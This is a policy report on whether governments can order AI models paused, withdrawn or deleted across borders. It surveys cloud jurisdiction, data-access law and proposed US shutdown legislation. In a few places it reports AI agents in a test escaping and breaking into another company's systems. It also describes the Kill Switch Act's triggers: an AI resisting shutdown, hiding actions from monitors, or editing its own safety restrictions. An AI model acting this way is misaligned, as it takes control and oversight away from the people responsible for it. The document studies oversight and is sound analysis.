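A home state can shut down a copy through the developer only if the developer still controls that copy. Suppose the Emirati company had insisted on holding its own keys and running the model without any connection to the developer. An American order to the developer would then end technical support and deliveries of new versions, but the existing copy would keep running. To stop it, the US government would have to ask the UAE for help or threaten the Emirati company's business in the United States.

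Some European clouds already have this kind of structure. Meinhardt and colleagues describe S3NS, which is built on Google's technology and majority-owned by the French company Thales, and Bleu, a French joint venture built on Microsoft's. In both, a local company runs the cloud and controls administrators' access. This is meant to block foreign demands for data, such as those under the US CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies hold abroad. It would also make it harder for a foreign government to have a model there shut down, but the cloud would not be fully independent because its underlying technology still comes from American companies.

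Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud offers weaker protection against US orders. Only staff who live in the EU operate it, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so the US government could order Amazon to instruct those subsidiaries.

Microsoft lets customers of its Sovereign Public Cloud keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and revoke access at any time. For a hospital that uses an AI model, these keys protect its records but give it no power over the weights. If the customer is the model's developer, the keys may protect the weights, in which case revoking them would stop the cloud company from loading the model again. A copy that is already running might continue until someone restarted the machines, because the chips need unencrypted weights to run the model.

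A host state can also forbid compliance with a foreign shutdown order. Suppose Japanese hospitals relied on the model, and Japan told the cloud company's local staff to keep it running. The staff would have to disobey either Japanese law or their American employer. Engineers in the United States could still try to stop the copy remotely, but Japan could have the local staff disconnect the site from outside administrators. Japan would probably prevail, because both the machines and the people who run them are there. Microsoft and Amazon take such conflicts seriously enough to have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read this as an admission that the companies' European customers remain exposed to US jurisdiction.

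Developers also lose control when they hand over a copy completely, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos. In the California case, the Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The Northern District of California found no explanation in the government's record of how Anthropic could do so, and the government did not challenge Anthropic's evidence that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. By the August 2026 ruling, the government had largely dropped the argument.

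A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate decision to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026) relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two courts disagreed about how much risk Anthropic posed, but their accounts of the technology are compatible, because a developer can influence a model's behavior before delivery and still be unable to switch it off afterwards.

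The agencies that used Claude therefore had to remove it themselves. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to take Anthropic's products off all their systems. Civilian agencies moved faster, in some cases within hours, mostly by blocking their employees' access. Blocking access stops an agency from using the model but does not shut the model down. A judge suspended the measures later that month.

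In the six-copy example, the US government holds the classified copy, so it could shut it down. If the copy were on a British network instead, an order to the Delaware developer would not stop it. One such network is the cloud Amazon has built for British intelligence agencies, which Meinhardt and colleagues class as disconnected, or "air-gapped", though they note doubts about how isolated some air-gapped systems are. If the network were fully isolated, only Britain could stop the copy, and the US government would have to ask it to do so.

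## When one country's order reaches servers in another

The six-copy example assumed that a government can order a company on its own soil to act on machines abroad. Courts and legislatures have argued over that assumption for more than a decade, in disputes about email, search results and office software. None of these disputes concerned model weights, but they are the closest precedents. Most were about handing over data, though a few were about cutting off a service, which is much more like shutting down a model.

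### The Microsoft Ireland case

In December 2013, US investigators in a drug-trafficking case obtained a warrant for the contents of an Outlook email account. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States. The messages were in its data center in Dublin, and the company asked the courts to cancel the part of the warrant that covered them because they were stored in Ireland. Prosecutors replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the messages from the United States.

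In July 2016, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, sided with Microsoft in *Microsoft v. United States* (2016). The court presumed that an American statute applies only inside the country unless Congress indicates otherwise, and it found no such indication in the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law behind the warrant. It read that law as mainly protecting users' privacy, and concluded that the invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin, where Microsoft would retrieve the messages. Faegre Baker Daniels' *Second Circuit Stored Communications Act Warrants Cannot Reach Overseas Data* explains that the ruling gave the warrant the same territorial limits as a traditional one.

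The government asked the full Second Circuit to rehear the case. The judges split four to four in January 2017, which left the ruling in place. The dissenters in *Microsoft Corp. v. United States* (2017) thought that the important act was the disclosure, and that it would take place in the United States.

The argument that a US order for data stored abroad is domestic, because the disclosure happens in the United States, would be weaker for a shutdown. If a US official told an engineer in Texas to erase a file in Dublin, the file would disappear in Ireland and nobody would disclose anything in the United States. A US order to shut down a copy abroad would therefore be easiest to defend under a statute that expressly covers conduct abroad.

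The Supreme Court had already heard arguments in the Microsoft case when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018. The law requires providers to produce data they control, wherever it is stored. On April 17 the Court ruled that the law had made the case moot, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

### How the CLOUD Act works

The US *CLOUD Act* (2018) requires companies that carry people's messages, or that store and process data for the public, to "preserve, backup, or disclose" the contents of communications and customer records, even if these are abroad. Investigators must still meet the requirements of the 1986 law. To get the contents of messages, they normally need a warrant from a judge who finds probable cause to expect evidence of a crime.

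*Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire, 2020) explains that the deciding factor is now the provider's "possession, custody, or control" of the data rather than its location. The Act doesn't define the phrase. American courts have long used it in civil cases, but they disagree about whether control means a legal right to obtain a document or just the practical ability. Suppose a US parent company has signed away its right to data on its European subsidiary's servers, but its engineers still have working passwords. The company would have control under the practical test but might not under the legal one.

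The CLOUD Act lets a provider challenge an order on narrow grounds. The provider has 14 days to apply, and must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. A judge then weighs, among other things, both governments' interests, the penalties the provider might face abroad and the importance of the data to the investigation. If the other country has no agreement, the provider can rely only on comity, an older doctrine under which American courts take account of foreign law.

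These agreements let each country's investigators send orders directly to companies in the other, without going through that country's government. The US Department of Justice promoted them as a way for trusted partners to get evidence faster, because a sharp rise in requests for legal assistance had slowed the traditional route. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. They cover evidence of serious crime and don't allow either government to have a service stopped.

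### Whether the Act reaches model weights

The wording of the CLOUD Act supports only a small part of the common claim that it lets the US government reach any AI model on American-owned servers. How much it supports depends on who holds the weights and why.

The provision does not appear to cover weights that a developer keeps on its own machines, because they are neither a customer's message nor a record about a customer. It could well cover the prompts that customers send and the answers they receive.

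The claim is stronger if the developer rents storage from a cloud company, because the developer is then a customer and the weights are data it has given the provider to store. A prosecutor could plausibly treat the weights as stored contents and seek a warrant if they were evidence of a crime. The Google-managed version of Claude is a harder case because Google uses those weights to run its own service.

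Even a successful demand would only give investigators another copy of the weights, and the original would keep running. The current text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *18 U.S.C. § 2713*, contains no power to suspend, disable or delete anything. The duty to preserve data could delay a deletion, because under the 1986 law investigators can require a provider to keep records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and can renew the request for another 90.

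US prosecutors don't need the CLOUD Act to obtain a developer's own files, because courts were enforcing subpoenas for documents that companies held abroad decades before the Act passed in 2018. An official who wants a model paused or erased needs a different law.

### Laws that forbid compliance

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign judgment or official decision ordering a company to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A company that transfers the data without such an agreement or another lawful ground risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

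An order to switch off a model transfers no personal data, so Article 48 of the GDPR wouldn't prevent it. Whether the article protects weights from disclosure depends on whether they contain personal data, which European regulators assess case by case. The Data Act, a newer law, limits foreign governments' access to non-personal data that cloud companies hold in the EU, but it doesn't cover shutdown orders either.

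France has had a broader law since 1968. It forbids giving foreign authorities economic, industrial or technical information for use as evidence, except through treaty channels. Weights would plausibly count as technical information. An individual who breaks it faces up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000.

A Canadian case tested the French law. In 2024 an Ontario court ordered the parent company of OVHcloud, a French cloud company, to give police the account data linked to four internet addresses, which was stored on servers in France, Britain and Australia. French officials warned the company that it would break the 1968 law if it complied directly, and offered to process a treaty request quickly. In September 2025 the Ontario judge upheld the order anyway, reasoning that OVHcloud did enough business in Canada to fall under the court's authority. The company challenged the decision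 in a higher court.

European debates about foreign access usually focus on American companies, but here a Canadian court used much the same reasoning against a European one. A French developer with customers in Canada could face a similar demand. Because the 1968 law doesn't cancel such an order, the developer could be punished in France for obeying it or in Canada for refusing.

In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, the legal affairs director of Microsoft France, about the same kind of conflict. Senators asked him to guarantee, under oath, that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. He said he couldn't, but added that no such transfer had ever happened. Advocates of European clouds often cite the exchange, but it concerned disclosure of data and doesn't show whether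 Microsoft could or would switch off a French service.

The EU's blocking statute is more useful against a shutdown, because it also forbids EU companies to comply by ending a service. In 2018 Deutsche Telekom cancelled the phone and internet contracts of the German branch of Bank Melli Iran, which was under US sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the statute can apply even if no US official has ordered the cancellation. If the evidence suggests a company was complying with the sanctions, the company must prove it had another reason. The court also let national judges consider whether keeping the customer would cause the company disproportionate losses.

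The statute leaves two large gaps in protection against losing access to a model. It applies only to the foreign laws on its list, which the EU drew up to counter US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It also binds companies incorporated in the EU but not their foreign parents, so even if it forbade an Irish subsidiary to disconnect a customer, the American parent's engineers could still do so remotely.

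### Court orders with worldwide effect

Courts have also ordered companies to change a service for users everywhere. Equustek, a small Canadian technology company, accused a former distributor of selling copies of its products online. Google removed hundreds of the distributor's pages, but only from its Canadian search site. A court in British Columbia then ordered it to remove the distributor's websites from its results worldwide, and in 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two. Google was not based in Canada or a party to the original dispute, but the court had authority over it because it did business in the province.

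This order is closer to a shutdown than the Microsoft Ireland case, because the court told a company to stop doing something on computers around the world. In the terms used for models, it was a withdrawal, because the distributor's websites stayed online and anyone who knew the addresses could still visit them.

Google then obtained a ruling in California that the order was unenforceable in the United States. The Canadian Supreme Court had said Google could ask for a change to the order if obeying it would break another country's law. When Google asked, the British Columbia court refused in 2018, because the court in California had found only that Google was free to ignore the order in the United States, not that obeying it would be illegal.

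Other courts have been more cautious. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that the right to have search results removed did not require Google to remove them outside the EU, though it did not rule out national authorities ordering this. In 2024 an Australian judge declined to extend an order requiring the social network X to hide a video of a stabbing from users worldwide. A country with many of a developer's customers might therefore persuade its courts to order a global withdrawal, but could not count on it.

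### Two customers cut off in 2025

Sanctions can interrupt a service without an order to the company that provides it. A government forbids dealings with a person or organization, and the company has to work out what it may still do. In 2025 this happened to two Microsoft customers.

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court during the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

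These accounts agree that Khan lost access to his email while the court remained a Microsoft customer. It is unclear from them whether Microsoft closed the account or the court did so after talking with Microsoft. Either way, moving the mailbox to a Dutch server would not have helped, because the sanctions applied to Microsoft as an American company. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

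Russia's Rosneft owns about 49 percent of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara on July 18, 2025, and within days its staff lost access to Outlook and Teams. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, arguing that the company had suspended the service without notice and on its own reading of EU rules, although Nayara had paid for its licences and neither American nor Indian law required a suspension. Microsoft restored the service on July 30 and said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU.

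EU sanctions were apparently enough to interrupt Microsoft's service to Nayara in India, though neither company is based in the EU. Microsoft has a large business in Europe to protect. It also has one in India, which may explain why the suspension lasted only about a week.

A government could use sanctions in the same way to withdraw a closed-weight model from a particular customer. To withdraw a model from all foreigners, a government needs a broader measure, such as the export controls behind the June 2026 order to Anthropic.

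### Localization rules and sovereign clouds

Some governments try to reduce this exposure by requiring companies to keep data inside the country. Russia has required this for its citizens' personal data since 2015, and China requires it for personal and other important data held by operators of critical infrastructure. These rules make it easier for the host state's police to seize the data, but they don't stop a foreign government from asking the company's headquarters for it.

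Localization offers even less protection against a shutdown. The developer's home state can still order one as long as the developer can log in and stop the local copy.

Sovereign clouds are meant to keep control of the machines local, but whether they succeed depends on their design. A French-run cloud such as S3NS could refuse an American order to switch off a model if it held the weights itself. If it only passed requests to a developer in the United States, the developer could end the service at any time.

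In 2025 Microsoft promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use it if necessary. This could keep a cloud service running after a cutoff, but the promise doesn't cover the weights of closed models owned by other companies.

Buyers have found it hard to compare such offers, so the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) introduced a scale for them. The lowest level, SEAL-0, describes a service entirely under non-EU control. At the next level, SEAL-1, EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce.

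### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed writing graded sovereignty into law. According to its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three non-EU companies control over 70 percent of the European cloud market, and customers there risk losing service because of decisions made abroad. The proposal would require public bodies to buy cloud services that meet one of four "Union assurance levels". The criteria, set out in the Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), treat access to data and disruption of service as separate risks.

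| Level | Who may control the provider | Foreign access to customer data | Foreign disruption of the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone, if the provider is established in the EU | Data normally stays in the EU, with no specific test of foreign access | No specific test |
| 2 | Anyone, if the provider is established in the EU | A foreign-controlled provider must show that it has prevented access | It must also show that it has prevented disruption and that its owner can't make it apply foreign sanctions |
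| 3 | EU owners, or owners from a country the Commission has approved | As at level 2 for providers from approved countries | As at level 2 for providers from approved countries |
| 4 | EU owners only | No foreign-controlled provider qualifies | No foreign-controlled provider qualifies, and no foreign entity may control the software's development |

Providers assess themselves for level 1. The other levels require an independent audit and a yearly review. Each government would decide which of its activities matter for public order, and those would need level 2 or higher. The rest could use level 1, which offers no specific protection against a foreign shutdown. *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, by the law firm William Fry, gives around a fifth as the expected share of public-sector workloads at level 2, and suggests that an American provider might have to ring-fence its European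 operations to qualify.

An American-owned provider could reach level 3 only if the Commission approved the United States. One condition for approval is that the country has no measures to compel a cloud provider to "degrade or disrupt" its service. The proposal counts remotely hosted AI systems as cloud services, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), so the June 2026 order makes it hard to argue that the United States meets this condition for AI. The criteria guard against interference by governments and companies outside the EU, but a provider at any level would still have to obey a lawful shutdown order from its own member state.

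How the criteria apply to closed-weight models depends largely on whether auditors count weights as software. The criteria cover software, exclude hardware and don't mention weights. If weights count as software, a level 3 provider could run an American model on its own machines, as long as it blocked any remote feature that might disrupt the service and had a plan for switching to an alternative. The model would fail at level 4 because its American developer controls how it evolves. If weights don't count as software, these safeguards might not apply to them.

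The proposal also lets a public body buy an unrecognized service if no recognized one can supply what it needs and no reasonable alternative exists. A ministry might qualify for this exception if it wanted the most capable American AI model and found that only the developer would run it, and the exception would then apply where Europe is most dependent.

Critics disagree about whether the proposal is too strict or too weak. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), written for the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the proposal discriminates against foreign companies. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) finds it more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence as an information-security problem. For shutdowns, level 2 and above would be a real improvement on Article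 48, which doesn't deal with disruption, but most private companies could ignore the levels. The Commission could impose some duties on private operators in critical sectors, and Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that telecom companies are already wary of plans to make sovereignty requirements mandatory for them.

The Act was still a proposal on November 18, 2026, when the European Parliamentary Research Service updated its briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Parliament and the member states can still change the criteria. The rules would apply one year after the law enters into force, which means the end of 2027 at the earliest. Public bodies that had to change providers could take up to another 12 months.

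## Powers the United States already has and those proposed

The CLOUD Act gives US officials no power to stop a model, and Congress has never passed a law for that purpose. The table lists the closest existing powers except export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026.

| Power | Who may act, and against whom | What they must find | How a company can challenge it | Likely result |
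|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president, against dealings with foreign countries or nationals | A national emergency that comes at least largely from abroad | Lawsuit | Withdrawal from foreign users |
| Information-technology supply-chain rules | The Commerce Department, against technology linked to a foreign adversary | An unacceptable security risk | Reply to the department, then a lawsuit | Withdrawal from the US market |
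| Defense Production Act, Title I | The president or six agencies, against companies in the United States | The order would promote the national defense | Appeal to the agency, then a lawsuit | Possibly a pause |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | The president, against radio stations and some electronic devices | War or national emergency, and a security need | Lawsuit | Possibly a pause |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | The head of an agency, against a supplier | The supplier poses a supply-chain risk | Lawsuit, in some cases directly in an appeals court | The agency stops buying |

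None of these powers clearly allows the government to order a model deleted. The Federal Trade Commission has secured deletions, but only in settlements over models built with illegally collected data, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, an Institute for Law & AI memo that reviews most of these laws.

### Emergency powers over foreign dealings

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) authorizes most US sanctions. After the president declares a national emergency, the act allows the government to "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The president could use it to prohibit an American developer from selling access to its model abroad, or to allow such sales only after a safety test. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

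IEEPA gives the president no authority over a purely domestic sale, such as a subscription for a customer in Ohio. But a ban on foreign users could still affect that customer. In June, Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't tell which of its users were foreign.

The main legal obstacle is the Berman Amendment, an exemption that protects trade in "information or informational materials", such as publications, films, photographs and news feeds. In 2020 two federal courts blocked President Trump's attempt to use IEEPA to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, because they thought the ban probably violated the exemption.

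Nobody knows whether the exemption covers AI models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is arguable that both a model and its answers are informational materials, and therefore considers IEEPA an even weaker basis for an access ban than export controls. The argument seems stronger for the answers, which are text that people read. The Institute for Law & AI, discussing free speech, says that weights are instructions for a computer that no human can read. A court might therefore let the president stop a developer from sending its weights abroad but not from letting its model answer a foreign customer's questions.

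The information-technology supply-chain rules derive from IEEPA through Executive Order 13873 of 2019, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit American communications technology. In 2024 the Commerce Department used the rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States or updating the copies already there. Those copies still ran but no longer received protection against new viruses.

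The department could treat a Chinese AI service the same way. It could forbid American cloud companies to offer an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, but it could not recall downloaded copies. The rules are a poor basis for action against an American developer because, as the Harvard Law Review notes, they target imports and require officials to identify a foreign adversary.

### The Defense Production Act and the dispute over its reach

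Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to let the government direct industry during the Korean War. Title I lets the president put government contracts ahead of a company's other work and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for the national defense. Officials could try to pause a model by filling a data center with priority government work, leaving no room for the model, or by ordering a developer to put other projects ahead of a dangerous one.

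Either would be a new use of the Act. The Institute for Law & AI says that ordering developers to work on something else would be unprecedentedly aggressive, and that no administration has used the power to allocate resources since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the priority power to get more masks and ventilators made, a use close to its original purpose.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act can restrict AI at all. The dispute began when President Biden relied on the Act for the reporting rules in Executive Order 14110. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that this went too far, because the Act's stated policy is to ensure adequate productive capacity and supply, and past presidents mostly used it to obtain physical goods. The Institute for Law & AI finds this objection legally dubious, because Congress has repeatedly widened the definition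 of "national defense", which now includes emergency preparedness and the protection of physical and digital critical infrastructure.

That history supports a broad reading of the emergencies in which a president may use the Act, but it is weaker evidence that a president may use it to stop production. Biden's order only demanded information, under a section that expressly allows the government to collect it. A shutdown order would have no such clear basis. Critics of the wide definition include Grabow (2026), whose *The Defense Production Act* describes the law as a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention.

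In February 2026, the Pentagon cited the Act in an ultimatum to Anthropic (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). The Pentagon wanted freer use of Claude, so the threat was meant to keep a model available. In September, President Trump cited the Act as one reason the government already had enough power to handle AI threats. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported experts' warning that nobody had tested such laws on frontier models, and that the Act would expire in December unless Congress renewed it.

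The Act could also support a pause that developers want. Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects the companies from antitrust lawsuits over what they do under those agreements. Rival developers could use this protection to agree to pause large training runs. Without it, they might avoid such an agreement for fear of prosecution.

### Closing the machines themselves

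Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is the only power in the table directed at equipment. In a war or national emergency, the president may close or take over radio stations. The same power covers any device that emits electromagnetic radiation within a wide range of frequencies and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles.

Congress was thinking of radio transmitters that might guide enemy aircraft. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the wording arguably covers most computers and data centers, but says no president has ever used the section and doubts that courts would accept that reading. If they did, the president could pause every model in an American building, including foreign developers' copies, but the files and any copies abroad would survive.

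### What the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic changed

Agencies can exclude a supplier they consider a security risk. The Pentagon did this to Anthropic in March 2026, after the company insisted on limits to the military's use of Claude, such as a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued two designations under different procurement laws, so a California court and an appeals court in Washington ruled separately. The California court found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court upheld the other in September by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

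The designation ends Pentagon purchases and can prevent contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but it doesn't require Anthropic to shut down any servers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public in November, while the appeals court's ruling was in force. A designated developer therefore loses one group of customers but can keep operating if it has many others.

The government can also set rules through its contracts. The Institute for Law & AI thinks courts would probably let the president add AI safety conditions to federal contracts. One condition might require a supplier to be able to shut down its models. A developer could avoid this requirement by giving up government work, and Anthropic has shown it is willing to risk losing that work.

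### What Executive Order 14409 declines to authorize

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up a voluntary program in which developers let the government examine advanced models before release. The review can last up to 30 days and focuses on hacking abilities and other security concerns, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

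Under Section 3(c), the program does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer that refuses a review or ignores the result therefore breaks no rule in the order. Perez adds that the order doesn't specify who may halt a model already in use. The order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution punishes users after the fact and leaves the model running.

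The government can still pressure a developer through this voluntary system. In June, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest at the government's request. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the reviews are when the government can respond to a refusal with export controls. The order leaves such powers in place, so its practical effect depends on how willing officials are to use them.

### State laws that require reports

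California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier developers and places its strictest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report. Developers that break either law face fines, but neither law lets an official order a model shut down. Perez finds that state AI laws generally don't give officials this power.

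California came close to adopting a shutdown requirement in 2024 with a bill called SB 1047. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and their developers would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as ending the model's training and ending the operation of the model and any modified versions wherever the developer controlled them.

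A full shutdown under SB 1047 would have been only a pause, because the developer could have kept the weights, and it would not have applied to copies outside the developer's control. The bill also covered operators of large computing clusters, who would have needed a way to cut off customers training or running such models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

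After the veto, experts convened by Newsom recommended more transparency, and SB 53 followed that advice. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state dropped that ban when it brought the law into line with California's.

Congress may limit state laws further. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas including incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In November one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one.

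### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, a House bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. They introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The published draft is dated July 13, so the disclosure can't have shaped its wording.

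The bill would give new powers to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. These powers would apply to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company would be covered if it operated such a system, offered it to others as a service and, together with its affiliates, had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

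The revenue test could exempt the newest and most capable models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. Officials could avoid the problem by treating all versions of Claude as one system, or by changing the definitions, which the bill requires them to update every year.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. Officials writing the detailed rules would have to consider milder steps too, including slowing the system, giving it fewer chips, disabling one dangerous ability and moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version. They would also have to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

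The secretary could issue an emergency order only after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence and finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
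- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the order as a way to stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in that a dangerous ability alone isn't enough for an order. It would probably not have supported the June order to Anthropic, which followed a report that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The text is also broader than the description, because a system that hid a minor action from a monitor could trigger an order even if it hurt no one.

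The bill doesn't count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing." As Broadband Breakfast points out, the OpenAI breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the event that drew attention to it. Officials could argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's computers, but the bill doesn't specify whether it did.

After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and its records of the system's activity, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify this, inspecting the site if necessary. Because the company would have to preserve the weights, an order could pause or withdraw the model but never delete it. Investigators could study the preserved copy afterwards, but anyone who stole it could run it.

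The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no criteria for lifting one.

Under the bill, fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A $20 million fine is almost 15 days' revenue from the system for a company that just met the revenue threshold, but about three and a half hours' worth for a company with a hundred times the revenue. Very large developers might take the fine less seriously than the power the attorney general would have to ask a court to intervene.

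### Copies the bill might miss

The bill identifies companies by what they operate and sell, and doesn't mention where copies of a model are kept. It wouldn't create a register of copies, so officials checking a shutdown would depend on the company's own list. The bill wouldn't cover a government agency with a copy on a classified network, because the agency doesn't sell access. It also wouldn't cover an operator that only rented out the building.

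A cloud company that runs a model itself, as Google does with one version of Claude, could be covered in its own right if it earned enough from that model. If Google didn't earn enough, the secretary would have to give the order to Anthropic, which might not be able to stop machines that Google manages.

The bill mentions foreign countries only when it allows investigations there, so a developer ordered to stop its servers in Dublin could resist with the argument that Microsoft used in the Ireland case. Adding a sentence to the bill that says whether such orders cover copies abroad would settle this.

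### Arguments over the bill

Supporters say the bill would fill a gap. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, points out that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful models. Some of Perez's evidence supports this. He had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, kept 1,213 and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of those. Where someone could have stopped an AI agent but nobody did, what was missing was mostly technical capacity. But the incidents involve many kinds of AI, so they are weak evidence about the few large companies the bill covers.

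A second argument for a written law is that it would be fairer than the alternatives. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado criticizes the government for presenting its evidence orally in the June dispute with Anthropic and never publishing a standard for imposing or lifting the restrictions. She wants Congress to require written notice, time to fix a problem and an appeal. The Kill Switch Act provides an appeal and calls for proportionate action, but it lets the secretary act first and hear the company's objections later. Acting first makes sense when a system is already out of control, but it is harder to justify for the less urgent incidents the bill covers.

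Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, thinks the debate is misguided and that policymakers should require monitoring instead. He told NBC News that AI systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist shutdown (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). If Gates is right, developers can already comply with much of the bill at little cost. His objection also doesn't settle who should have the authority to order a shutdown when a company doesn't want one.

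The hardest objection to answer is that the bill can't reach open-weight and foreign models. If one of them has the same dangerous ability as an American closed-weight model, Maldonado argues, shutting down the American model may send users to one that no US official can stop. She would make the government show first that the ability isn't available elsewhere, a test the bill doesn't include. The test would matter most when officials feared misuse by people, and much less when a system was itself acting against instructions, because stopping that system would end the immediate danger.

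In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. In the next Congress, Democrats would control both chambers and Lieu would be House Democratic caucus chair. A new version would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump had threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

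The Senate has not agreed on a shutdown law either. In September, Republican John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to include a way for humans to shut down their systems. A single objection defeats such a request, and Republican Rand Paul objected, warning that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. Semafor reported that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were drafting a separate bipartisan bill, which Cruz said would address catastrophic biological and nuclear risks.

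## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

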